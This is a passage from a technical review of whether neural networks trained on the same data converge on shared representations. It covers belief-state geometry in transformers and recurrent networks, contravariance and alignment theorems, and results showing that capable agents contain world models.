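An observer who starts watching at an unknown point has the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Suppose the first token is 1. Then $\eta T^{(1)}$ is (1/6, 0, 1/3), and dividing by its sum, 1/2, gives the new belief (1/3, 0, 2/3). If a 0 follows, the same procedure gives (1/3, 1/3, 0), which is divided by 2/3 to get (1/2, 1/2, 0). To the observer, that 0 is equally likely to have been the random bit or the fixed 0.

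If the tokens arrive in the other order, the belief goes from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/3, 2/3, 0) and then to (0, 0, 1). The observer now knows that a random bit comes next. After "10" and after "01", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the next two tokens have different probabilities:

| Next two tokens | After "10" | After "01" |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
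| 11 | 1/4 | 0 |

A network that treated "10" and "01" as the same would predict the next token just as well as one that kept them apart. But if that token is a 0, the one after it is certain to be 1 in the "10" case and 0 in the "01" case. A network that had merged the two could do no better than 50/50 there, for a loss of 0.69, compared with 0 for a network that had kept them apart. Next-token training therefore rewards a network for remembering information that doesn't help with the next token but does help with later ones.

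For a recurrent network this amounts to a proof. Suppose that the network's whole hidden state is the same after two different pasts. It will then respond identically to any continuation, so it will give each continuation the same total probability in both cases. If its next-token probabilities are all correct, the two pasts must really have the same future. A recurrent network with the lowest possible loss must therefore be in different states after any two pasts with different futures. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, group together all pasts with the same future and show that these groups are the least a predictor can remember if it is to go on predicting optimally. (There are related theorems about agents with low regret, which concern acting as well as predicting.)

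The proof concerns information alone. The state has to change when the belief changes, but the network could encode the belief in any convoluted way. One reason to hope for a tidier arrangement is that the probability of any continuation $w$ is a linear function of the belief:

$$\Pr(w\mid\eta)=\eta\,T^{(w)}\mathbf{1}$$

where $T^{(w)}$ is the product of the matrices for the tokens in $w$. Beliefs that lie close together therefore imply similar futures, and a belief halfway between two others implies the average of their futures. Whether trained networks preserve this arrangement is an empirical question.

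### A fractal in the residual stream

The main test by Shai and colleagues used a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states, each matched to one of the tokens A, B and C. At each step, the source stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token matched to the resulting state with probability 0.85, and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

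With three states, a belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. An observer who starts at the centre and sees an A moves to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A leads to (0.975, 0.013, 0.013), whereas a B leads to (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Each token maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted region inside it, and the next token does the same to the result. The beliefs an observer can reach therefore form a fractal, with small copies of the pattern inside larger ones. A network would be unlikely to contain such an elaborate shape by accident, so looking for it is a demanding test of whether the network tracks these beliefs.

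The researchers trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-entry residual stream on sequences from this source, giving it only the tokens. They then fitted an affine map from its activations $a$ to the observer's belief, $\eta\approx Wa+c$. In the final layer, they found a plane in which the activations reproduced the fractal.

They ran several controls to check that the fit was not due to chance. A map fitted to 20 percent of the data worked about as well on the remaining 80 percent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the overall shape but broke the link between each input and its belief, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. The fractal was also absent at the start of training and formed gradually as the loss fell.

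In Mess3, one can calculate the belief from the next-token probabilities, so this source cannot show that a network stores more than those probabilities. A second source, Random-Random-XOR, can test this. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer can reach 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-token probabilities.

No single layer represented these beliefs well, but an affine map recovered them from the concatenated activations of all layers at a position. The network's representation preserved differences between beliefs even when they did not affect the next-token probabilities. Distances between pairs of true beliefs predicted the corresponding distances in the representation with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities.

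The final layer unsurprisingly lacked these distinctions, since it only has to produce next-token probabilities. The joined vector gives the regression several times as many inputs, which makes this result somewhat weaker than the one for Mess3.

Optimal prediction does not require a linear arrangement of beliefs either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, with weights Rick Goldstein set by hand, that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Training must therefore be partly responsible for the linear arrangement in the trained network. They also acknowledge that they had not tested whether their network updates its beliefs by a procedure like Bayes' rule.

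### The same beliefs in recurrent networks

Shai and colleagues expected other architectures, including Mamba, to represent the same beliefs. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) tested this for a transformer, an LSTM, a GRU and a plain RNN. Each network had four layers of 64 units and was trained to predict the next token in eight-token sequences.

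The "quantum" and "post-quantum" in the title describe the sources, and only in an abstract sense. The data are ordinary sequences of tokens, and the networks run on ordinary computers. The labels refer to the smallest machine that could generate the data:

- A classical source needs only a finite HMM. Mess3 is the example.
- A quantum source would need an HMM with infinitely many states, but a small quantum system could also generate it. For a source called the Bloch Walk, a single quantum bit would be enough.
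- A post-quantum source is beyond any finite HMM and any finite quantum system, yet a short list of numbers with a linear update can still describe it. The example is the Moon process.

In the last two cases the update formula is essentially the same as before, but the entries of the vector are no longer probabilities of hidden states and the matrices can contain negative numbers. The belief in the Bloch Walk is a point $(u,v)$ in a disc. With the settings that Riechers and colleagues used, the four tokens have probabilities

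$$\Pr(0),\Pr(1)=0.25\pm0.069\,v,\qquad \Pr(2),\Pr(3)=0.25\pm0.069\,u$$

At the centre of the disc, all four symbols are equally likely. A 2 moves the point to about (0.27, 0), so another 2 becomes slightly more likely than a 3. If a 0 comes next, the point moves to about (−0.26, 0.27), which flips the sign of $u$ and makes 3 more likely than 2. A network can carry out this update with a few ordinary numbers, whereas a machine that lists each hidden state separately would need an infinite list.

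Riechers and colleagues compared the angles between pairs of beliefs with the angles between their representations in the transformer and the LSTM. The $R^2$ was between 0.99 and 1.00 on all three sources, compared with 0.36 to 0.88 for a classical approximation that uses only the last three tokens. For the GRU and the plain RNN, they compared regression errors, which were also much lower for the true beliefs than for the approximation. Untrained networks of all four types fitted the true beliefs poorly, so training had produced the match.

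This is direct evidence that networks with and without attention can have the same structure, which the theory predicted beforehand. But it is evidence about decodable information more than about global geometry, because the researchers measured the angles after the affine map had fitted each network's activations to the true beliefs, and such a map can undo any amount of stretching. The theory predicts no more than this, since the beliefs for the smallest model of a source are unique only up to a linear transformation.

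Mess3, the Bloch Walk and the Moon process also test memory less than they might seem to, because their next-token probabilities determine the belief. Any network that predicts the next token perfectly must therefore contain the belief in some form. A fourth source, FRDN, is more demanding because it has only two tokens, so a single number gives its next-token probabilities, but its belief takes three numbers. All four architectures represented this belief well too, with a much lower error than untrained networks.

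Riechers and colleagues call the result universal, but they tested 16 small networks with a single random seed. They also used the same training objective in every experiment, so their results can't separate the effect of prediction from that of the data. Networks can also represent the same beliefs and still differ in other ways, as the LSTM in Fu and colleagues' number experiments illustrates.

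### Different routes to the same belief

Each belief update depends on the previous belief. A recurrent network can compute these updates directly, because it also processes tokens one at a time. A single attention layer in a transformer processes all positions at once, so it cannot use the belief it would have computed at the previous position.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a one-layer transformer does instead. They trained it on variants of Mess3 and examined its weights and activations before and after the feedforward part of the layer. Attention first builds an approximation that treats every past token as a separate piece of evidence about the current state $S_d$:

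$$r_d=\pi+\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Big(\Pr(S_d\mid x_j)-\pi\Big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any tokens arrive, and each term in the sum is the correction due to one token considered alone. In the trained network, each of the three tokens had a value vector pointing towards a different corner of a triangle. The attention weights depended almost entirely on how far back a token was. If the source moves to each of the other states with probability $m$, a token $n$ places back should have a weight proportional to $(1-3m)^n$. For $m=0.15$ the weight should fall by 45 percent with every step back, and the trained network's weights matched this closely.

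How much a token should change the belief depends on the tokens before it. In the earlier example, the first A raised the probability of its state by 0.52 and the second by only 0.12, because the observer was already nearly certain. A sum of separate corrections misses this, because an A at a given distance contributes the same amount whatever the other tokens are. The activations after attention therefore form a different fractal from the true one. The feedforward part of the layer then stretches and compresses that fractal until it resembles the true one.

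The theory also predicts that this method should fail when $m$ is greater than 1/3, because the factor $1-3m$ is then negative. With $m=0.4$, a source now in the first state will be there at the next step with probability 0.2, below the average of 1/3, and at the step after that with probability 0.36, above the average. The contribution of a token should therefore alternate in sign with distance, but attention weights cannot be negative. As predicted, transformers with one attention head represented the beliefs incompletely and had a higher loss. Adding a second head solved the problem because the two heads wrote vectors in opposite directions and together produced the alternating pattern. A recurrent network doesn't need this arrangement, because its weight matrices can contain negative numbers.

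Piotrowski and colleagues studied only small transformers and one family of sources, and the theory matched the networks best when the tokens were only moderately informative. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes another method that deeper transformers could use. It combines the updates for neighbouring tokens in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. This construction proves that such a network can exist, but not that training finds it. Still, the one-layer case shows that a transformer can reach the same final beliefs as a recurrent network by a different mechanism.

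### Why attention weakens the guarantee

The proof that a recurrent network must keep track of a belief state relied on its hidden state containing all its information about the past. A transformer can also look back at earlier tokens, and *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that this difference matters. The paper uses a broader definition than the one above, counting any vector as a belief state if one could generate the whole future from it with the right probabilities, even if the encoding is not linear.

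The first counterexample is a source that emits ACA or BCB with equal probability. The second letter is always C, so a transformer can produce the same final vector after an initial A as after an initial B. After the C, it can predict the third letter by attending to the first. This transformer has the lowest possible loss, even though its final vector after the first letter contains no information about the third.

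In this example the lowest layer at the first position still contains the letter, so a probe that read all the layers would find it. If a slightly longer source produces the sequences ACCA and BCCB, such a probe could fail at the second position. The transformer only has to predict another C there, and at the third position it can look up the first letter, so no layer at the second position has to contain that letter. A recurrent network would have to carry the letter through both Cs. A state-space model such as Mamba would also have to carry it in the states inside its layers, but not necessarily in its residual stream.

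A model trained to predict several future tokens can still produce the same vector for prefixes that have different continuations. One counterexample has four equally likely sequences, DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. The last two letters are the same after D and different after S. A multi-token model predicts each of these letters through a separate output layer. Each letter taken alone is equally likely to be A or B after either prefix, so the correct predictions are identical and the model may produce the same vector for D and S. That vector would then not represent whether the two letters match.

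These theorems prove only that such networks can exist. Training may well produce something better, as it did for Random-Random-XOR, where the beliefs were missing from the final layer but could be recovered from all the layers together. But the argument from optimal prediction shows only that recurrent networks must store beliefs. For transformers, it makes this a reasonable hypothesis.

Hu and colleagues also designed an objective that does guarantee a belief state. Their Belief State Transformer has one encoder that reads the beginning of a sequence forwards and another that reads the end backwards. From the two resulting vectors, it predicts the token that follows the beginning and the token that precedes the end. If all these predictions are correct, one can generate the future from the forward vector, starting with the last token and using each new token to help predict the one before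 it. The forward vector must therefore contain everything about the past that matters for predicting the future.

"The Belief State Transformer" compared training objectives on a path-finding task. The network receives a list of connections that form several arms around a centre, and a goal at the end of one arm. It must write out the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first step is difficult, because every later node has a single successor. Next-token training teaches a transformer to follow the arms but not to choose between them, so it does no better than picking an arm at random. The Belief State Transformer model solved all three versions of the task. Training on the whole path at once solved the version with two arms of length five, but failed with more arms or longer ones. All the methods used the same amount of data from the same source, so the difference was due to the network's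 design and objective. This is closer to a causal test than the belief probes are, but it measured performance, not internal similarity.

### Training a transformer to predict its own next state

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) obtains a similar guarantee with less computation. Its method, NextLat, adds a small network to an ordinary transformer during training. This network receives the transformer's final vector $h_t$ and the next token $x_{t+1}$, and has to predict the transformer's next final vector, $h_{t+1}$. If it succeeds, and the next-token probabilities are also correct, $h_t$ must be a belief state, because one can choose a next token from $h_t$, calculate $h_{t+1}$, and repeat to the end of the sequence without using earlier tokens.

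In the ACA and BCB example, if the transformer had the same vector after A as after B, the small network would receive that vector and the same C in both cases. It could not predict two different vectors from identical inputs, so the transformer can lower its loss by having different vectors after A and B. The extra objective puts the transformer under much the same pressure as a recurrent network, without changing its architecture.

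The researchers tested several objectives on 91 million random taxi routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. The street map has 4,580 intersections, so the ideal belief is simply the current intersection and the destination. Every model chose a legal turn every time on routes like those in training. The other measurements differed:

| Training objective | Same continuation after different routes to the same place | Effective number of dimensions | Valid routes after random detours |
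|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 65% | 160.1 | 85% |
| Eight further tokens, predicted separately | 64% | 57.7 | 95% |
| Eight further tokens, predicted jointly | 32% | 215.8 | 87% |
| NextLat | 71% | 52.7 | 95% |

The second column shows whether a model treats two routes as equivalent once they have reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination, as a model with a perfect map always would. The third column shows how many directions the final vectors effectively occupy.

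These results bear directly on the claim about multi-step prediction, since only the objective changed and the data stayed the same. Training to predict further ahead affected the representations, but not in a consistent direction. Predicting later tokens separately cut the number of dimensions by nearly two thirds, while predicting them jointly increased it by a third. Only NextLat improved on next-token training in all three respects. "Multi-step prediction" is therefore too broad to identify a cause without specifying what the network predicts.

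NextLat also found a link between the two kinds of architecture. The small network can run by itself as a recurrent network, starting from the transformer's vector for the first token. Teoh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to track five objects through sequences of 12 rearrangements. The transformer failed on longer sequences, but the small network was more than 95 percent accurate on sequences of 36. At least in this task, a recurrent network could use a state that it had learned from a transformer's representations.

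In ordinary language models the gains were small. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on a set of benchmarks rose from 58.8 to 59.2 percent with the better of two settings, while next-token prediction became slightly worse. NextLat also helped Mamba on the path-finding task. Mamba already compresses the past, so in principle it has to store a belief, but evidently that does not make the belief easy to learn.

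Teoh and colleagues did not study the structure of the representations beyond measures like these. An obvious next step would be to train a transformer and an LSTM on the same data, with and without the extra objective, and check whether the objective makes their representations more alike.

### From toy sources to natural-looking text

The HMMs in Shai and colleagues' experiments had three to five states and two or three tokens. Researchers could calculate the correct belief for every input and fit the probes to those beliefs. They can't do this with ordinary English because nobody knows its hidden states. A belief about everything relevant in a text would also need far more dimensions than any residual stream has, so if language models represent such beliefs at all, they must compress them.

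In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) propose that a predictor can compress what it tracks by keeping a separate belief about each source of its data. They combined five small sources into one by giving every combination of their outputs its own token, which made 432 tokens. Nothing in the data marked a token as having five parts. Each source has a three-dimensional state, so a single belief about all five varies in $3^5-1=242$ dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only $5\times2=10$. When the sources are independent, the separate beliefs contain the same information as the single one.

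The trained transformers used about 10 dimensions, with the belief about each source in its own subspace at right angles to the others. Larger models with room for all 242 dimensions did the same. With independent sources, the 242-dimensional version would have predicted equally well, so something in the architecture or the training process favoured the compact one. When the sources interacted, separate beliefs lost some information, but the transformers still learned them first and added dimensions later. As in Mess3, the next-token probabilities here determine the beliefs, so the experiment tests how a network arranges them, not how far ahead it predicts.

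Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, moved closer to real language by hiding an artificial variable in text generated by a language model. Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea added one of eight directions to its activations at each token, subtly shifting its choice of words. Jerpelea arranged the directions, which had no natural connection, in a ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea knew this rule and could calculate Gemma's probabilities under each direction, so the ideal belief was still computable for every token.

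A transformer with 110 million parameters then trained on these documents from scratch. A linear probe recovered the ideal belief with an $R^2$ of 0.49, and its best guess at the active direction was right 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the ideal observer and 12.5 percent for random guessing.

Much of this did not depend on learning the ring. Jerpelea trained a second transformer on documents in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. On the original documents, the probe for this model still reached an $R^2$ of 0.41, because a run of tokens in one state reveals that state regardless of what came before. The difference of 0.08 between the two models may reflect knowledge of how the states follow one another. It disappeared when Jerpelea examined only the part of each document before the first change of direction, as one would expect if the first model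 used the previous state to anticipate the next.

Jerpelea also tested whether the model arranged the eight states themselves in a ring. Their average activations seemed to form one, but memory could have produced this effect, because just after a change the activations still contain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour. Jerpelea therefore repeated the analysis on the start of each document. The ring was no longer visible in the two main directions of variation, but a more specific search found a plane in which it accounted for 38 percent of the variation between the states. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one fitted best. In the model trained on random jumps, the true order did no better than most others.

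This ties the arrangement to the order of events in the training data, since both models were trained on the same eight directions. The planted variable is still far simpler than anything in real English, and the ideal belief was available only because Jerpelea had built the source. Both of these 2026 studies used only transformers. No one has yet tested whether a recurrent network would divide its beliefs into separate subspaces or place the eight states in a ring.

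## Whether harder tasks leave fewer possible solutions

Belief states describe what a good predictor has to keep track of, but a network could arrange that information in many ways. An argument by Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins would limit the possible arrangements too. They developed it in the philosophy of neuroscience to explain why trained networks resemble brains, but it applies equally to comparisons between two networks. They reasoned that the harder a task is, the fewer networks can do it, and so the more alike those networks should be. They call this the contravariance principle because the number of solutions goes down as the difficulty goes up.

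### The contravariance argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Task A is harder than task B if every network that solves A also solves B.
2. Among networks of a given size, the harder task therefore has no more solutions than the easier one.
3. Networks from a smaller set of solutions resemble one another more.
4. Some real tasks, such as sorting photographs into a thousand categories, are hard enough to leave only a narrow set of solutions.
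5. Therefore, separately trained networks that succeed at such a task will be alike inside.

The second premise follows from the definition in the first, but most pairs of tasks can't be ranked by difficulty under that definition. For example, neither predicting English text nor sorting photographs counts as harder, because a network that does one can't do the other.

The third premise does not follow from anything before it. Suppose a single number between 0 and 10 describes each solution to an easy task, and a harder task rules out everything between 1 and 9. The harder task has a fifth as many solutions, but two picked at random are 4.7 apart on average, up from 3.3. The shell eyes and eyespots of chitons may be a real example of two good designs with little in between.

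Still, the premise is plausible for many tasks. A network could tell a square from a triangle on a grey background by counting dark pixels or by checking one corner, but neither method would work well for recognising a thousand kinds of object in natural photographs. By this reasoning, researchers should look for convergence in difficult, realistic tasks and expect little in simple ones. The dispute over clocks and pizzas is then weak evidence against the principle, since modular addition is easy. Unfortunately, easy tasks are also the ones for which researchers can work out a network's mechanism.

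### Why rotated units stop matching

Yamins and Nayebi replace the third premise with theorems about layered networks. Each unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Their main example of this function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

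Let $z^A(x)$ be the vector of sums in one layer of network A, before the ReLU, and let $z^B(x)$ be its counterpart in network B. The layers are weakly aligned if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) that loses no information turns one into the other for every input:

$$z^B(x)=T\,z^A(x)+a$$

They are strongly aligned if each unit in A has its own partner in B, equal to it apart from a constant factor.

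The two networks in the toy case of cups and cats were weakly aligned but not strongly aligned, because one was a rotated copy of the other. That difference was harmless as long as the next layer could undo the rotation. With a ReLU in between, it no longer can. Take two layers of two units, in which B's sums are again A's sums rotated by 45 degrees, and five inputs:

| Input | A before ReLU | A after | B before ReLU | B after |
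|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, 0) |
| 5 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |

Suppose that the next layers of A and B are also weakly aligned. Two inputs that are identical in one network's next layer must then be identical in the other's. Inputs 2 and 4 are identical in A after the ReLU, so B's next layer can't use B's first unit, the only one that separates them. Without that unit, inputs 2 and 5 are identical in B, so A's next layer can't use A's first unit. Without that unit, inputs 1 and 2 are identical in A, so B's next layer can't use B's second unit either. B's next layer is therefore identical for every input, and A's must be too. The rotated networks can be weakly aligned on both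 sides of the ReLU only if neither network uses these units.

The general proof relies on the kink in the ReLU. When the sum in one of A's units passes through zero, the response of the next layer changes slope. An affine map that loses no information cannot remove this change, so B's next layer must change slope at the same inputs. It can do so only where the sum in one of B's units passes through zero. Some unit in B must therefore reach zero at exactly the same inputs as the unit in A, which makes it a multiple of that unit.

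The argument works only for units that affect the task. Yamins and Nayebi call a ReLU unit "used" if its sum takes both signs on the task's inputs and the next layer gives it a non-zero weight. They then measure difficulty by $m(\varepsilon)$, the smallest number of used units with which a network of the given design can bring its loss down to $\varepsilon$. If a layer of network A has $d$ units and A reaches that loss, their weak–strong theorem guarantees that

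$$\text{share of A's units with a partner in B}\ \ge\ \frac{m(\varepsilon)}{d}$$

For example, if the task requires using at least 1,000 of the 3,072 units in a layer, at least 33 percent of the units must match. This measure fits the earlier definition of difficulty, because if every network that solves task A also solves task B, then A requires using at least as many units as B. Unlike the definition, it can also compare unrelated tasks.

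Even where the theorem applies, two networks with matching units may differ in global geometry. A unit's activations may be ten times as large as those of its match, and one network may contain several copies of a unit that the other has only once. Yamins and Nayebi note that such duplication can make CKA and RSA differ arbitrarily between networks that have the same axes.

### From the last layer backwards

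The weak–strong theorem assumes that the networks are already weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers. The "zippering" theorems assume this only at the last layer and work backwards. If the last layers agree, one can write the same function as a sum over the units of either network:

$$c^A+\sum_j u_j\,f\big(z^A_j(x)\big)=c^B+\sum_k w_k\,f\big(z^B_k(x)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the ReLU or softplus, a smoothed version of it, $z^A_j(x)$ is the sum in one of A's units, and $z^B_k(x)$ is the sum in one of B's. The other letters are constants and weights. Each term bends in a particular place. If neither network has redundant units, the bends of the total almost always determine the individual terms, so the units on the left must match those on the right. The layer below the last is therefore strongly aligned. The same reasoning applies to the layer before it, and so on towards the input.

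Networks with redundant units can produce the same outputs without having the same internal organisation. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)=t$, a pair of units can pass a number on unchanged, so a designer could insert a layer of such pairs at different depths in two networks without affecting their outputs. Yamins and Nayebi exclude this padding by requiring minimal networks. They prove that the remaining exceptions need an exact coincidence among the weights, which has probability zero if the weights vary freely.

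The name comes from an observation in image classifiers similar to AlexNet. When researchers predicted one network's activations linearly from another's, the fit was good before each nonlinearity, worse after it and good again at the next weighted sum. This is evidence that the networks are weakly aligned throughout, but also that their axes don't match completely, since units with exact partners of the same sign would still match after the ReLU.

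Real networks never agree exactly in their last layer, so there is also an approximate version of the theorem. If the error at the last layer is $e$, the share of units at an earlier layer that match with accuracy $\theta$ is at least

$$1-\frac{e^2\prod_\ell L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2\,d}$$

where $L_\ell$ limits how much the error can grow in one step back. These factors multiply. With ten steps, a factor of 2 at each and a layer of 1,000 units, the theorem guarantees nothing about 90 percent accuracy unless the error at the last layer is below about 0.003. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these factors for any real design.

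### Whether large networks meet the conditions

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is "probably inevitable", but only for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. Large models may not be minimal. The one-hidden-layer networks that McCracken and colleagues trained on modular addition without embeddings learned all the available frequencies, even though a handful would have been enough. Yamins and Nayebi reply that a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the units in each layer. They point out that larger language models keep reaching lower loss, so the extra units seem to be useful. That is a reasonable guess about $m/d$, but nobody has measured the ratio, and zippering also requires that the units not duplicate one another.

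Training may also lead to exceptions to the approximate theorem, which requires that no layer flattens any direction completely. Almost all random weights meet this requirement. But *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (Umar and Laio, 2026) relies on a well-known result that linear networks starting from small weights tend towards weight matrices of low rank, which flatten most directions. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why training should favour the exceptions and leave the question open, but the behaviour of linear networks is at least one reason to check.

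Agreement at the last layer is a stronger assumption than it appears. Models with identical outputs satisfy it, but models can have nearly identical losses without satisfying it, as the example of swapped cat and dog labels showed. For language models, the argument that a shared task leads to shared representations therefore lacks its first step, from the shared task to agreement at the last layer.

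The main theorems also compare networks with similar layered designs, although the numbers of layers and units can differ if the layers correspond. Yamins and Nayebi extend the theory to transformers, where strong alignment applies to the feedforward units and attention heads, but the residual stream is only weakly aligned. This may explain why Kapoor and colleagues, who examined vectors from the residual stream, found no shared axes in vision transformers. Searching for shared axes among the feedforward units would test the theory fairly directly. Yamins and Nayebi expect the same ideas to apply to recurrent networks, but their main theorems do not compare an LSTM with a transformer. An LSTM's gates and a transformer's attention work so differently that it is unclear which units in one network should correspond to which units in the other.

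### Learning about an agent from its bets

A second group of theorems concerns what any competent agent must know, whatever its design. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that can see the full state of their environment and pursue multi-step goals. The environment is a set of states and actions, with a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. They proved that an agent's choices reveal these probabilities if the agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

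In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose a door opens on 30 percent of pushes. With its first move, a robot commits to pushing the door ten times and seeing it open either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. A robot that maximises its chance of success chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is 0, 1 or 2, and "at most $k$" from $k=3$, because the probability of at most $k$ openings rises from 38 percent at $k=2$ to 65 percent at $k=3$. The value of $k$ at which the robot switches reveals its estimate of how often the door opens.

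Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, turns these bets into a formula that also covers agents that choose at random. If $q_k$ is the probability that the agent bets on "at most $k$" out of $n$ attempts, the estimate is

$$\hat P=\frac1n\left(\sum_{k=0}^{n}(1-q_k)-\frac12\right)$$

with negative values counted as zero. For the ideal robot, ten pushes give 0.25 and a hundred give 0.295. With a single push, the robot bets on "at most $k$" for both $k=0$ and $k=1$, and it would do the same if the door opened on 1 percent or 49 percent of pushes. The choice shows only that the probability is below one half.

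Richens and colleagues prove a related result about agents whose goals end after one step. Such an agent has to pick the action more likely to reach the goal, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely. It behaves the same way whether its two options succeed 90 and 80 percent of the time or 2 and 1 percent. Its behaviour therefore puts no useful limit on any individual probability, even if it performs perfectly on these goals.

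For longer goals, Richens and colleagues call the number of sub-goals the depth $n$ and assume that, on every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Its choices then determine each probability with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The bound shrinks as $n$ grows, even for poor agents. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals 10,000 sub-goals deep, it still reveals a probability of 0.3 to within about 0.02. The bound is less useful for rare events, because an error that is small in absolute terms can be many times the probability itself.

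Few real agents have a guaranteed level of success on every goal. Nayebi assumes only a low average regret, where regret is the relative shortfall from the best possible chance of success. If one side of a bet has an 80 percent chance, an agent that always picks the other side has a regret of $1-0.2/0.8=0.75$. An agent with a regret of 0.075 can therefore pick the wrong side at most 10 percent of the time. Bets close to 50/50 reveal little, so the proof sets them aside. With one convenient choice of where to draw that line, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most about

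$$\frac{1.73}{\sqrt n}+1.5\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average regret, plus a term that shrinks as $1/n$. Only the parts that depend on $n$ shrink with depth. An average regret of 0.02 leaves a possible error of 0.03 however deep the goals are, because an agent can have a good average and still be wrong about a few parts of its world.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, still requires success on every goal but allows the agent to choose at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. Under these conditions, an agent cannot avoid learning about its environment by acting at random.

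These results give a reason to expect competent agents to converge on the same information, since any two in the same world must approximate the same probabilities. But the proofs use only an agent's choices, not its internal structure. They add little for a language model, because it outputs its probabilities directly and we don't need to infer them from bets.

### Memory up to relabelling

Nayebi gets closer to a result about internal structure by considering agents that see only part of their environment and have to remember the rest. Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance after one history and a 20 percent chance after another, but the agent's memory is the same in both cases. The agent must then bet the same way both times, so its average regret over the two histories is at least 0.375. An agent with low regret therefore can't have the same memory after histories that call for opposite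 confident predictions. The argument resembles the proof that a recurrent network has to distinguish pasts with different futures, but it also applies to imperfect agents and covers only the distinctions that the bets test.

Nayebi's Corollary 5 applies this to two agents. It assumes that

- both agents face the same family of bets and their regret approaches zero;
- the bets are rich enough to expose every pair of histories that calls for different confident choices;
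- neither memory makes any distinction beyond those that the confident choices require.

The two memories must then be equivalent, in that a fixed, invertible rule translates each state of one into a state of the other.

Such a rule can be an arbitrary lookup table. One agent might store "sunny", "cloudy" and "rainy" as 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and the other as three scattered points in a thousand-dimensional space. The recoding need not be affine, so a linear probe that works on one memory might have no counterpart in the other, and the distances between states could be completely different. In terms of the five levels, the corollary guarantees less than linearly decodable information.

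The result also depends heavily on the last assumption, minimality. Low regret ensures that both memories make the necessary distinctions between histories, but without minimality they could make others too. Transformers violate minimality by design, because their record of every earlier position distinguishes far more histories than the bets require. A recurrent network has to discard more, but its training doesn't require it to discard everything irrelevant. The theorem therefore supports a shared minimum of information between a transformer and an LSTM, which may differ in everything they store beyond it.

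### Many tasks on one map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested whether more demanding training makes networks more alike. The "world" was the positions of 5,075 real cities, and small transformers learned to answer questions about them without ever seeing coordinates. A typical training text was "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which gives the distance between two numbered cities. Other tasks were to find an angle, a compass direction, the area of a triangle or the perimeter of a shape, or to decide whether a city lay inside a region or whether two line segments crossed.

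Networks trained only on distances arranged the cities in threads, those trained only on angles arranged them in a sheet, and those trained only on compass directions arranged them in separate clusters. A linear probe could still recover the coordinates in most cases. This is another example of shared information without shared geometry. The task caused the difference in geometry, since the cities and the architecture were the same.

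Training on two or three tasks at once made the networks more similar. Park compared only networks that had no task in common, and their average CKA rose with the number of tasks each was trained on, levelling off at about 0.85 in most layers examined. The single-task networks had also reached high accuracy on their own tasks, so better performance alone does not explain the increase. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the amount by which it inflates CKA depends on the width of the networks and the number of inputs, and adding a task need not change either.

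Under the definition in the first premise, learning two tasks is harder than learning either alone, so the experiment varies difficulty. It also varies the data, because each new task adds a new kind of question. Networks with no shared task resembled each other because they had learned about the same map. That result is closer to the version of the argument behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis than to contravariance itself. Networks trained on the same tasks from different random starts also varied less when there were more tasks, and this result bears most directly on contravariance.

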